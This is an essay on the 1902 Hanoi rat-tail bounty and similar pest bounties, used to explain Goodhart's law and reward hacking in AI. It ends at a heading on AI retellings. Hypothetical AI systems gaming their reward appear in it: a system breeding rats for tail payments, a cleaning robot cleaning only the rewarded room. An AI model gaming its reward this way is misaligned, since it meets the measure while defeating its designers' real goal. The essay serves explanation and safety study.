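# The Hanoi rat-tail bounty of 1902 and its use as a warning about AI systems that game their goals

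## What happened in Hanoi in 1902

In the spring of 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi, worried about bubonic plague, set out to exterminate the city's rats. It sent hired Vietnamese crews into the sewers, then offered the public one cent for each rat's tail. People handed in thousands of tails. About three months later officials found that people were cutting the tails off living rats, bringing rats in from the countryside and raising them on farms, and the government ended the bounty.

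Michael Vann, a historian at California State University, Sacramento, came across the campaign in 1995 in a colonial archive in the south of France. He was bored and had requested a file named "Destruction of Animals in the City" for its morbid title, he told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a 2020 interview that shares its name with Vann's book on the subject. He had no economic lesson in mind, and the phrase "perverse incentives" was new to him when the producers of the radio programme Freakonomics telephoned him in 2012 to talk about it.

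### The terms

Hanoi offered a bounty, a payment to anyone who showed proof of having killed a pest. The proof was a rat's tail. The tail was a proxy, something the government measured and paid for in place of what it wanted, which was fewer rats. This proxy works only while each tail comes from a dead rat, but a rat can lose its tail and live. Cut and release means taking the tail for payment and letting the rat go.

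A perverse incentive is a reward that encourages behaviour contrary to its designer's purpose. The bounty of one cent per tail was one, because it gave people a reason to want more rats. When such a reward makes the original problem worse, economists call this the cobra effect, after a story about British India. The finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told a version on Freakonomics in which a governor in Delhi paid for dead cobras, residents began farming them, and the farmers released their cobras when the payments stopped. On the same programme, Vann proposed renaming the cobra effect the "rat effect".

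Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before the bounty, a count of severed tails in Hanoi would have been fair evidence of dead rats, since hardly anyone had another reason to cut one off. Once each tail earned a cent, the count also rose with the effort people put into producing tails.

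The last two terms come from work on artificial intelligence. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a stated objective without achieving what its author intended. In Hanoi the stated objective was to bring in a tail, and a man who cut off a rat's tail and released the rat had met it in full. Reward hacking is specification gaming by an AI system that gets high reward in a way its designers did not want. The reward is a numerical score for the system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An AI system rewarded for each tail it brought in would be reward hacking if it learned to breed rats.

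### The city, its sewers and the plague

France seized Hanoi in the 1880s and began rebuilding it almost at once. The French pulled down pagodas and temples to make room for straight, wide avenues, government offices and villas. They left the Old Quarter, a neighbourhood of 36 streets, to the Vietnamese and Chinese. Vann told Franceschini that roughly 90 per cent of the population lived there, on a third of the city's land, while the French Quarter and an administrative and military district to the west took up the rest. In 1897, only 950 of the city's roughly 102,700 residents were European.

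Building in Hanoi went furthest under Paul Doumer, Governor-General of French Indochina from 1897. His term ended in 1902, the year of the rat hunt, and the capital moved from Saigon to Hanoi that same year, according to 北田's doctoral thesis on colonial medicine in Indochina, *仏領インドシナにおける植民地医療・公衆衛生の展開* (2024). Doumer wanted a Paris in the East, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, and his programme included bridges, boulevards, an opera house and sewers. Neatorama's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre of 1902 Did Not Go as Planned* (2017) puts the length of pipe under the city at more than nine miles.

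Access to plumbing depended on race. French villas had running water and flush toilets. Most people in the Old Quarter fetched water from public fountains, and collectors carried their waste away in buckets before dawn. The quarter had little more than gutters for drainage. The French justified the whole renovation as a fight against disease, and Vann does credit the new water and sewer systems with helping against cholera, which French troops from Algeria had themselves brought to the city. The sewers also served a symbolic purpose. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann argued that the French meant colonial Hanoi to display order and permanence, even though their hold was shaky and pirates still threatened the city from the Red River.

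Meanwhile, the third plague pandemic was spreading through Asia. It had begun in the Chinese province of Yunnan in 1855 and killed over 80,000 people in Guangzhou. It reached Hong Kong in 1894, then spread to India and later to Manila, Honolulu and San Francisco. Officials in Tonkin, as the French called northern Vietnam, had watched it for years before the rat hunt. A Hanoi newspaper of June 1895, transcribed in Entreprises coloniales' *Direction Sante Tonkin*, reports that the head of the health service had just left for the port of Haiphong to deal with hygiene because plague had flared up again in southern China, Hong Kong and Macao.

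By 1902, doctors knew what to look for. Alexandre Yersin, a Swiss-born French bacteriologist, had identified the plague bacillus in Hong Kong in 1894. The British would not let him use their laboratories, so he worked in a hut of wood and thatch and bribed morgue guards for samples. In 1898 Paul-Louis Simond, another French researcher, worked out in British India that rats and their fleas spread the disease. British scientists were slow to accept this. The French in Hanoi had less excuse for ignoring it, because Doumer ordered Yersin there in 1902 to found a medical school. Yersin was among those who feared that plague would arrive from southern China by steamship or rail.

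Trying to kill rats was therefore reasonable, and other governments were doing it too. Hong Kong's rat-catchers killed 77,763 rats in 1901 and 117,839 in 1902. Despite the new science, French health experts still singled out the Chinese as carriers, as Vann wrote in a passage quoted in Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*.

The sewers gave rats a place to live and a way into homes in the French Quarter. Vann believes brown rats reached Hanoi as stowaways from China. He names both ships and the railway from Yunnan, but the first stretch of that railway, from Haiphong to Hanoi, opened only in July 1902, so the rats of that spring more likely came by ship. The sewers offered them miles of dark tunnel with no predators. Rats could also climb the pipe to each flush toilet in the French Quarter, and residents began to report rats coming up the outflow pipes and out of the bowls. The Old Quarter,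 which had buckets and gutters, had far fewer such entrances.

This frightened and humiliated the French. They thought of plague as a disease of the people they had conquered, but the rats that carried it were climbing out of the plumbing that was supposed to set French houses apart. Vann described the hunt to Gilbert as an attempt to prevent an epidemic. He said on Freakonomics that plague did reach European households in some of the outbreaks after the sewers opened.

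### From hired crews to an open bounty

The campaign began in April 1902. Investigators had found that the rats were arriving through the sewers, so the authorities hired crews of Vietnamese workers as professional rat catchers. The men crawled through human waste in narrow sewer tunnels, chasing animals that bit and might have been carrying plague. In June, French residents were complaining of filthy, foul-smelling catchers who climbed out of the manholes in their quarter with loads of bloody carcasses.

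The crews killed a great many rats, soon thousands in a day, if the official returns are right. It made no visible difference. Saigoneer gives the arithmetic: a single pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 offspring in a year, so a sewer system full of food and empty of predators refills quickly. Then the crews stopped cooperating. Vann told Franceschini that the sewer workers refused the job and went out on strike. (The exact order and dates of these steps are less certain than a summary makes them look.)

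The government responded by opening the hunt to everybody. According to Vann on Freakonomics, it appealed to the civic responsibility of Hanoi's Vietnamese residents. It also offered a cash bounty, usually reported as one cent a rat.

Officials then had to decide what would count as proof of a dead rat. They first considered having people bring in the bodies, but, as Vann told Gilbert, "You don't want thousands of dead rats at city hall". People feared plague that year, and collecting possibly infected carcasses in the middle of town would have been a poor way to protect residents. So officials told the catchers to bring only the tails, which were small and easy to count, and each rat had only one. The decision was practical, but it meant the government was now paying for something a person could supply without killing a rat.

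At first the scheme looked like a great success. People handed in large numbers of tails, and the health authorities believed they were finally reducing the rat population.

### What officials found

People thought well of the bounty for about three months. In the account Vann gave Gilbert, the first sign of trouble was tailless rats running about just outside Hanoi. A few might have survived a clumsy hunt, but the bounty also gave catchers a reason to cut off a rat's tail and let it go. The catcher still earned his cent, and the rat could breed more rats with tails.

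A health official inspecting a village just outside the city limits then discovered people raising rats. They cut off the tails and took them into town to collect the bounty. The village was in a belt of suburbs where smugglers and brothels operated out of easy reach of the municipal authorities. Further inquiry revealed other rat farms.

Officials also found that people were bringing rats into Hanoi from all over Tonkin to sell the tails, because no other place paid for them. Vann told Franceschini that the trade included "other rodents" too, which suggests that some of the tails the government bought did not come from rats. Of the three practices, this was the one that could involve actual killing, but the animals had posed no threat to Hanoi until people brought them there.

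Vann told Gilbert that the people who did this were Vietnamese resisting colonialism and outsmarting the colonial state, but on Freakonomics he joked that they were catching on to the entrepreneurial spirit the French wanted to instil in them. The second reading needs less evidence, because a poor household could want a cent for a tail without hating the French, and the people who farmed the rats left no account of their motives. The two readings are compatible, and some of the farmers may well have enjoyed cheating the French.

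The French were furious, Vann told Saigoneer, both at the trick and at having spent money on a scheme that was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi". Nobody had a census of rats to prove the increase, but rat farms and imported rats would certainly have tended to raise the number. Officials in the city had seen enough to convince them, and they cancelled the bounty.

### After the bounty

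Plague epidemics still struck Hanoi in 1905 and 1906. The *Journal officiel*, the French government's gazette, mentioned them in an August 1914 notice awarding the Legion of Honour to Adrien-Charles Le Roy des Barres, director of the city's hospital for Vietnamese patients. The notice, reproduced in Entreprises coloniales' *Hopital indigene Hanoi*, cites his conduct during the epidemics.

After the rat hunt failed, the authorities turned their attention from rats to the people who fell ill. They quarantined the sick in isolation hospitals called lazarettes, burned patients' belongings and often their houses, and seized the bodies of the dead. They still targeted rats where it was convenient. In one case that Vann described to Saigoneer, officials dug a pit of lye around a house and set the house on fire, and burning rats ran out.

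These methods partly reflected the limits of medicine at the end of the nineteenth century, when, as 北田 points out, doctors had few ways to control an epidemic apart from isolating patients. They also depended on colonial rule. Vann argues that French technocrats who felt hemmed in by democracy at home could ignore public opinion in the colonies and call on the army. He thinks the harsh measures worked better than the bounty, though he told Franceschini only that they "seem to have helped weaken the impact" of the disease. If the measures began soon after the hunt, as his account implies, they did not keep plague out of the city in 1905 or 1906.

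The people subjected to these measures hated them, and there were demonstrations across Hanoi. Vann learned what the protesters were saying from police reports of the time. They objected to losing their houses. They also objected to the seizure of corpses, because a family that never got the body back could not properly venerate the dead person as an ancestor. And they thought the measures were unfair, since plague had broken out in French homes too and nobody was burning those down.

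## How well the story is documented

The dossier that Vann opened in Aix-en-Provence in the spring of 1995 held about a hundred copies of the same form, each recording the number of rats reported killed in one day in Hanoi's first and second districts. The forms ran from April to July 1902. The daily totals began at a few hundred and soon climbed into the thousands. Vann told Franceschini that totals of 7,000 to 14,000 were not uncommon. After a peak of just over 20,000, the daily count fell to a few thousand, then a few hundred, then a few dozen, and the last form reported none.

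Vann could not learn from the dossier who had killed the rats, on whose orders, or why the killing stopped. He told Gilbert that he pieced the story together from a few more archival files, some memoirs and medical records, first in Aix and then in Marseille, Paris and Hanoi.

Michael Vann published his research in 2003 as "Of Rats, Rice, and Race", a thirteen-page article in volume 4 of the journal *French Colonial History*. He assumed that a few dozen colleagues had read it. After a Freakonomics interview in 2012, he found economists and business journalists citing him, and he decided to turn the article into a book. He made *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2018) with the artist Liz Clarke. About half of it is a comic, and the rest is essays and historical documents. The historian Jonathan Saha writes in *A Historiography of Great Animal Massacres* that the article has had "an unusual career".

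The popular accounts of the rat hunt draw on one historian, Vann, often by way of one another, so their agreement is mostly repetition and adds nothing to the evidence. They usually disagree because a writer has misread or compressed Vann, though in one case Vann's own accounts differ.

### Whose rats were they?

Most of the discrepancies are small. On Freakonomics, Vann read out 7,442 rats for 19 May and a peak of 20,114 on 12 June. Murder Is Everywhere's *Unintended consequences* (2017), a blog post based on an article in the online magazine Atlas Obscura, puts the peak at 20,112 on 21 June. Somebody probably reversed the digits when copying one of the dates. The payment varies too. Saigoneer gives one cent a rat, while Vann told Gilbert it amounted to a penny and told Franceschini it was "a few cents".

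The date of the bounty matters much more. In a question to Vann, Franceschini says the authorities announced it in April 1902. Vann did not correct him, and replied that the city had offered money for tails after the sewer workers' strike and that hundreds of thousands of rats "seemed to be killed". If this account is right, the forms from Aix record the number of tails. They cover about three months, as long as the bounty is supposed to have lasted, and the fall to zero would mark the bounty's end.

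Vann told the story in a different order on Freakonomics. Hired crews first went into the sewers, and the numbers on the list were the rats they brought up. The government turned to the public only after killing 20,000 rats in a day had made no noticeable difference. Murder Is Everywhere gives the same order, with 7,985 rats in the last week of April and 15,041 on 30 May, all before any resident was paid for a tail. If this is right, the famous figures did not come from the bounty. The bounty would have begun in late June at the earliest, and the three months before officials caught on would run into September, well after the last form. We would then know only Vann's statement that residents handed in thousands of tails.

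The crews probably came before the bounty. French residents' complaints about the rat catchers date from June, so the crews were still at work when the count peaked. The steady climb from a few hundred a day also suggests that the men were getting better at the job. A writer who says that residents brought in 20,000 tails in a day is therefore probably describing the crews' work. However, the crews and the bounty may have overlapped, and the later forms could mix the two.

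The totals deserve some suspicion, whoever caught the rats. On its peak day Hanoi reported about a sixth of Hong Kong's catch for the whole of 1902. Saha found a municipal report of 345,750 rats killed in Rangoon in 1920–21, an average of under a thousand a day. Rangoon's total shows that a colonial city could report hundreds of thousands of dead rats, but Hanoi supposedly did so in a single season. Vann has warned that colonial statistics were guesses, even when they look as exact as 20,114. According to Murder Is Everywhere, the crews were also paid per rat. If so, they had a reason to inflate the count even before the government offered a bounty for tails.

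### The evidence for cheating

The forms contain only totals, so they provide no evidence of the cheating. Vann relied on the other material for the claims about tailless rats, smuggling and farms, which are not equally well supported. When he listed that material for Gilbert, he did not say which document mentions which practice.

The rat farms are the best-supported part of the story. Vann attributes their discovery to a specific witness, the health official who was inspecting a village, and the other accounts agree. Now I Know's *The Worst Way to Calm the Rat Population* quotes the Atlas Obscura article, which calls health inspectors' discovery of farms on the outskirts "the final straw". The same passage mentions only "reports" that people were smuggling in rats from elsewhere, but Vann told Franceschini that officials had found a smuggling network.

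Accounts differ on where the tailless rats were seen. In the version Vann gave Gilbert, they were running around just outside Hanoi, while Murder Is Everywhere says French residents spotted them near their garbage. The location matters because a tailless rat in the French Quarter suggests that a catcher cut off its tail and released it there, but one in a suburban village could have escaped from a farm. The farmers also took tails from living rats, so Vann's evidence for the farms is also evidence that people cut tails off live animals. It is weaker evidence that catchers in the city did so and let the rats go.

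All of this testimony comes from the French side. Vann worked mainly from colonial archives and French newspapers, and the documents reprinted in Vann and Clarke's book include extracts from the newspaper *L'Avenir du Tonkin* and the memoirs of a colonist, Marius Borel. French officials were quick to believe that the Vietnamese were cheating them. But they would have had little reason to invent the embarrassing story that they had spent public money on tails from farmed rats, and they did cancel the scheme. It is reasonable to accept that people gamed the bounty, but the number who did so and the share of the tails they supplied are unknown.

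Writers often also say that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats than before. French officials thought so, but without a census nobody can tell whether the farmed and imported rats that got loose outnumbered those that residents killed. Murder Is Everywhere notes that plague killed over 250 people in Hanoi in 1906, but this doesn't settle the question, because rats breed fast enough for the population to have changed many times in the four years after the bounty.

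### The cobras of British India

The cobra story is much better known than the Hanoi one, but there is much less evidence for it. The German economist Horst Siebert named the effect in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, reports searching for records of the event in newspapers from 1868 to 1894, the journal of the Bombay Natural History Society and government files.

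The bounties were real. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, offered two annas for every venomous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. Over the year the government paid out £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 the government limited the reward to cobras and halved it.

That September, a British newspaper alleged that "some of the natives" had bred cobras for the money. It added that breeding was probably unnecessary, because the province had so much scrubland that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited. By 1877, the government of Bombay had declined to raise its rewards because this would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, but it cited no case of anyone breeding them.

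Ten years later the same government asked naturalists whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. H. M. Phipson of the Bombay Natural History Society replied that it was "highly improbable". As far as he knew, no cobra had ever bred in captivity. He thought the rumour came from people who collected snakes' eggs in the wild and kept them until they hatched, to claim the bounty on any venomous young. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office in London, also dismissed the idea, arguing that venomous snakes grew too slowly for breeding them ever to be profitable.

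Fayrer's argument is weaker if Phipson was right that people claimed rewards on hatchlings, because breeders would not have had to wait for the snakes to grow up. Phipson's point about captivity is a stronger objection, since nobody could have farmed cobras that would not breed. People who gathered wild eggs did not add to the number of snakes, because those eggs would have hatched anyway.

The Friends of Snakes Society found no prosecution and no contemporary record of a cobra-breeding operation, and concludes that the story "almost certainly never happened". That is a little strong, as a few people may have tried it without leaving a record. But the documents the society traced concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, while the version told on Freakonomics is set in Delhi. The society also found nothing to support the ending that gives the cobra effect its name, in which the cobras are released.

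Vann therefore has a good case for replacing "cobra effect" with "rat effect". In Hanoi, an official found people breeding rats in a village, whereas officials in India worried that people might breed snakes. The new name would still slightly overstate the evidence, because it would also imply that the scheme made its problem worse, and nobody measured whether that happened in Hanoi.

### The pigs of Fort Benning

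Researchers did measure it at Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia that began paying hunters for the tails of wild pigs in June 2007. The pigs were digging up rare plants, eating protected animals and disrupting training, and the base wanted to eliminate them. It paid $25 a tail at first and $40 from January 2008, after hunters complained about the price of fuel.

A team from Auburn University was already monitoring the pigs for another project. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, used that work to track the pigs in two areas of about 36 square kilometres each from July 2007 to February 2008. Cameras took a picture every three minutes at about two dozen sites baited with corn in each area. About 40 per cent of the pigs had no distinguishing markings, so the researchers estimated density from repeated counts, using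 a statistical model that does not require identifying individuals.

Hunters could claim the bounty in both areas, but bait, traps and night hunting were allowed only in the southern one. Night hunting there required special training.

| First survey to last survey | Southern area (bait allowed) | Northern area (no bait) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs per square kilometre | 1.52 to 3.52 | 1.58 to 1.95 |
| Average size of a family group | 4.0 to 13.3 | 5.6 to 13.7 |
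| Young per adult female | 1.06 to 3.38 | 1.00 to 2.91 |
| Pigs hunters reported killing during the study | 78 | 12 |

The density in the south more than doubled, by far more than the margin of error. The rise in the north was small enough that it could have been chance, although family groups there grew as well. Hunters reported killing 1,138 pigs across the whole base. The programme had cost $57,296 by then, or about $50 a pig, with $35,950 spent on bounties and the rest on bait and traps. Before the bounty, hunters had killed an average of 939 pigs a year. Ditchkoff and colleagues judged the new total comparable to that annual rate, so the army was largely paying for pigs that people would have shot anyway.

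That explains why the pigs did not decline, but the researchers attribute their increase mainly to food. The base gave hunters bait, and between June and October 2007 and again in February 2008 they spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of cafeteria waste around the woods. Robert Holtfreter, who led the fieldwork, said on Freakonomics that hunters would shoot three or four pigs at a feeding spot and leave fifteen others well fed and warier of the sound of tyres on gravel. At the same time a severe drought was easing, and that autumn the oaks dropped an unusually large crop of acorns. In the southern area 45 per cent of the pigs killed were adult males, perhaps because hunters wanted trophies, and shooting males does little to slow breeding.

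The faster growth in the south points to the bait, but the southern area was mostly bottomland hardwood forest and the northern one mostly pine, so the south probably got more of the acorns too. It had also started from an unusually low point. Earlier researchers had estimated 2.74 pigs per square kilometre there in 2006, so part of the doubling may have been recovery. And because the bounty covered the whole base, there was no area without a bounty for comparison. Even with hundreds of thousands of photographs, Ditchkoff and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. Hanoi's officials had no comparable data when they concluded that their bounty was leading people to breed rats.

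Some hunters at Fort Benning were suspected of cheating too. Each tail came with a form giving the location of the kill, and some of the locations made no sense to Holtfreter, who knew the ground. Thirty kills were reported at the top of a sandy hill where the army drove tanks. A local meat processor told Freakonomics that people occasionally rang to ask for spare tails, and a taxidermist said people had tried to buy them from a friend's pig farm. A biologist on the base said he had no record of it happening. Most people the programme's reporter spoke to had heard the rumours but did not think the practice was widespread.

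If people did hand in tails from farm pigs, that cannot be why the number of wild pigs increased. The army would have paid up to $40 for each of those tails, but the number of pigs in the woods would have stayed the same.

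## Why paying for tails failed

The bounty could work only if each tail came from a dead rat and each dead rat meant one fewer rat in Hanoi.

When a hunter cuts off a rat's tail and releases the animal, the tail is no longer evidence of a dead rat. Tails from imported or farmed rats can all come from dead animals, but killing those rats leaves Hanoi with as many as before. Honest hunting can also fail to reduce the population, because the survivors in a sewer full of food soon breed enough to replace the dead.

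### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Four people each spend a month earning a bounty of one cent a tail. Their costs include the value of their time. The importer and the farmer kill all their animals, and the last column excludes births among the city's own rats.

| Strategy | Tails handed in | Payment (cents) | Cost (cents) | Profit (cents) | Change in the city's rats |
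|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill city rats | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | −100 |
| Cut and release | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Import | 200 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Farm | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The government pays for 700 tails but gets rid of only 100 rats, so each rat removed costs seven cents instead of one. An official who assumes that each tail means one less rat will think the city has 700 fewer rats.

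The zeros for importing and farming leave out rats that escape from sacks and cages. Vann told Franceschini that the farmers let tailless rats go free to breed. If 30 of the farmer's rats get loose in the city, his row changes from 0 to +30. These two outcomes match the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). Under the weak version, pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, and under the strong version it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which version applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. Nobody has such data for Hanoi, so we can use their names for the outcomes but can't apply their proof.

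Farming rats is profitable whenever the bounty is higher than the cost of producing a tail. For the farmer in the table, that cost is half a cent, including feed, cages, the trip into town and the risk of punishment. The government cannot stop him by lowering the bounty, because the honest catcher spends 0.6 cents per rat and would quit first.

Suppose instead that farming cost 0.9 cents a tail. A bounty of 0.7 cents would then attract hunters but not farmers, at least at first. But city rats get harder to catch as they become scarce, and once catching one costs more than 0.9 cents, any bounty high enough to keep hunters working also makes farming profitable. Ditchkoff and colleagues cite earlier failed bounty schemes in which people made no extra effort when they thought the payment too low, and often turned to fraud or farming when it was high enough to be worth the risk of punishment.

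### Why let a rat go?

The usual explanation of cut and release, given by Saigoneer among others, is that people spared the rats so they would keep breeding. This explanation is weaker than it seems for a catcher in the city, because a rat's tail does not grow back. The released rat is worth nothing more to him, and he gains only if he later catches its young.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 people are catching rats and that a released female leaves 20 descendants that somebody eventually catches. On average, the man who spared her gets 20/500 of a tail, or 0.04 cents, and his rivals get the rest. Fishermen in open waters also gain little by leaving a fish to breed, so they overfish. The government in Hanoi wanted people to overhunt the rats in the same way.

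A catcher might still let rats go if killing them was more trouble than it was worth, or if he had a yard or a stretch of sewer to himself. *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, on the blog Unintended Consequences, gives a rat's gestation as a few weeks and its sexual maturity as six weeks, so a litter could grow saleable tails within a three-month bounty.

A rat farmer owns the young, so all 20 tails are his. He also gains by cutting the tail off a breeding female without killing her, because he can collect a cent for it immediately and keep her breeding.

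### Which kind of Goodhart failure it was

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. If Hanoi had given a prize to the district with the most tails, the winner's count would probably have been high partly because of luck or a clerk's carelessness. This happens with every inexact measure, even if nobody cheats.

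In extremal failure, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In causal failure, the person using the measure intervenes and changes the relationship, as when someone puts up enough windmills to alter the wind. The pig bounty at Fort Benning may be an example of causal failure, if the army's bait did help the pigs multiply.

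The tricks in Hanoi were adversarial failures, which require other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant call such a failure a "cobra effect" when the regulator has shaped those goals by offering an incentive. In a "normal cobra effect", the agent keeps its existing goals but also wants a high value of the measure. It then changes another cause of the measure, one that the regulator overlooked or that had never varied. One such cause was the number of rats that people around Hanoi bred for their tails, which had presumably always been zero until the government offered a cent for each tail.

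The paper also describes a non-causal version, in which people only select from what already exists. For example, a catcher might take the slow young rats and leave the breeding adults.

This use of "cobra effect" is broader than the economists'. It requires the measure to diverge from the goal but does not require the problem to get worse, so Hanoi qualifies even though nobody counted its rats. Manheim and Garrabrant call the Indian story a "supposed situation", but their summary of it has a gap. They say that the scheme led to more cobras than before, yet in their version the breeders kill the snakes, which does not add to the number at large. The increase depends on the story's undocumented ending, in which the breeders release the snakes.

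### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy can be gamed. They call a rule for behaving a policy, written π, and a reward function gives each policy an expected total score, J(π). Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a π and a π′ for which

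J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The tail bounty is hackable because a change in behavior can raise the number of tails handed in while lowering the number of rats removed from the city. For example, if rat catchers switch from killing city rats to farming rats, the tails handed in might rise from 100 to 300 while the rats removed fall from 100 to 0.

Killing the rats and releasing them without their tails do not pass this test as a pair. The definition requires the worse option to score higher on the proxy, but both bring in 100 tails.

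Such ties are easy to break, which is roughly why the main result of Skalse and colleagues is so discouraging. They show that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose between actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Suppose a man cuts tails and releases the rats in 99 months out of 100 and farms rats in the other. He averages 102 tails a month and removes no rats, so the proxy ranks him above the honest catcher. Wherever a proxy gives equal scores to two behaviours that differ in a way that matters, somebody can add a little of what it rewards to the worse one and make it score higher.

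Limiting the choice of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite list of policies with at least two different ways of behaving has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth the same to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because it would then score higher for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. Counting tails would have been safe in Hanoi if people could only have chosen how many city rats to kill.

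Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict. The bounty would count as hackable merely because a household that blocked its drains might keep out more rats than a catcher killed, yet earn nothing. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because an optimiser might not find the bad policy. People in Hanoi were very likely to find it, since anyone who had kept chickens could think of keeping rats.

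### What might have worked better

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the available policies or limiting how hard anyone optimises. Most remedies for a bounty do one or the other.

The obvious alternative is to demand whole carcasses, and Hong Kong did. In 1903 it paid rat-catchers five cents a rat, and they delivered the bodies to the public mortuary for examination. This rules out cutting off a rat's tail and releasing the animal. The examinations also showed that 3,476 of the 88,862 rats paid for by mid-July had plague. But staff had to examine the rats and handle infected bodies, which Hanoi's officials had wanted to avoid.

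Paying for carcasses instead of tails did not stop people from importing rats. The colony's plague report for that year, *The History of the Course and Relations of Epizootic and Epidemic Plague*, describes the "fraudulent import of rats" as rampant at the height of the season. Officials suspected that rats were coming from outlying villages, boats, Macau and Canton. Much of their evidence was hearsay. One inspector heard of a meeting where rats were delivered in parcels, but he arrived too late. There was stronger evidence in the government bacteriologist's trouble obtaining live rats for experiments while the colony was paying for 2,000 rats a week.

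Hong Kong also required catchers to label each rat with the address where they had found it, and officials disinfected that house. An inspector then found a group of catchers in a back lane, sorting rats and attaching addresses at random. There were also rumours that catchers were extorting money from householders by hinting that they might find a plague rat on the premises.

Louisiana runs a much stricter tail bounty for nutria, large South American rodents that destroy its coastal marshes. Hunters must hold a trapping licence, and the Coastwide Nutria Control Program pays only for animals taken from permitted coastal property during the open season. The Louisiana Administrative Code requires whole tails more than seven inches long, so nobody can cut one tail in two or cash in a very young animal. Hunters must also declare where and how they took the nutria and what they did with the carcass.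 Someone who imported, farmed or released nutria would have to lie on the form, but a tail is still the only physical proof they would need.

In the 2021–22 season Louisiana paid $1,222,944 for 203,824 nutria tails, or $6 each, according to the Coastwide Nutria Control Program (2022). One hunter brought in 9,778. The state judges success by a separate survey of the marsh rather than by those totals, and in April 2022 it estimated the damage at 4,682 acres. In a presentation, *Coastwide Nutria Control Program* (2026), Jennifer Manuel, a biologist with the programme, rates the bounty as cost-effective but lists "intense oversight" and the difficulty of managing fraud among its drawbacks. Louisiana had 200 active hunters to oversee that season, while Hanoi had opened its bounty to a city of about 100,000 people and had little control over the suburbs where the rat farms were.

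Changing a bounty's timing is cheaper. The blog Unintended Consequences suggests running a rat bounty for two weeks, then stopping for a couple of months. Two weeks is too short to raise a rat from birth, but it is long enough to import one or cut off its tail, and a farmer who expects another round can keep his breeding stock. The blog also proposes stopping cobra bounties without notice. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses secrecy and randomisation as general defences, but warns that secrecy makes a scheme seem less fair and reduces people's trust in it. People in Hanoi already had little trust in the French. Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could game a metric before adopting it. An afternoon of this would probably have revealed that people could cut off rats' tails and release the animals, and perhaps that they could farm rats.

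Paying wages stops all three tricks because an extra tail earns nothing, but it also removes the reward for catching rats. Hong Kong abolished its bonus in 1903 and put 14 men on a fixed $12 a month. They caught far fewer rats, though more of these came from houses, where they mattered most. A few years later, the special staff cost $720 a month, and the colony's medical officer thought they were not worth keeping because they irritated residents, who constantly obstructed them. In Hanoi, the hired crews had gone on strike.

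The most promising remedy is to pay contractors for leaving few animals alive, as New Zealand does with possums, which spread tuberculosis to cattle. Warburton, Hall and colleagues, in *A Contractor Industry that Underpins a National-Scale Pest Control Programme*, describe contracts that pay a company only if independent monitors catch few enough possums when they later trap a sample of the area. Waikato Regional Council sets the limit at 5 per cent for ground operations, or roughly five possums per hundred traps set for a night. Under such a contract, a company earns nothing for tails, and releasing animals would make it less likely to be paid. Infected herds fell from about 1,700 in the early 1990s to 35 in February 2016, though the contracts explain only part of the fall, because the programme also tested and slaughtered cattle and restricted their movement.

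The contractor can still try to cheat the sample by clearing the ground around the traps or bribing the monitor. The scheme therefore needs independent monitors, and somebody has to train, certify and pay them. Contractors who miss the target also have to do more work, and they will charge for that risk. Sampling can also take a lot of work. Ditchkoff and colleagues took nearly 875,000 photographs of two areas at Fort Benning, and their first estimate for the southern one still ranged from 1.19 to 1.93 pigs per square kilometre.

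To pay for a fall in the rat population, Hanoi would have had to hire contractors for whole districts, because no single resident can be paid for a decline that thousands of people helped to cause. It would also have needed residents to leave the traps alone. When Hong Kong officials put traps in Chinese houses, residents sprang them, because an infected rat would bring the disinfection squad. Plague also kills rats, so a contractor could have met his target because of an outbreak, just as the risk to people was rising. Hong Kong's plague report found that human cases could be expected within a fortnight of a clear increase in plague among rats.

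## How the story is used to explain AI, and how well it fits

Writers on AI safety mostly use the rat hunt to illustrate Goodhart's law, usually in a sentence or two. The details they leave out affect which kinds of AI failure the story can explain.

### Three retellings

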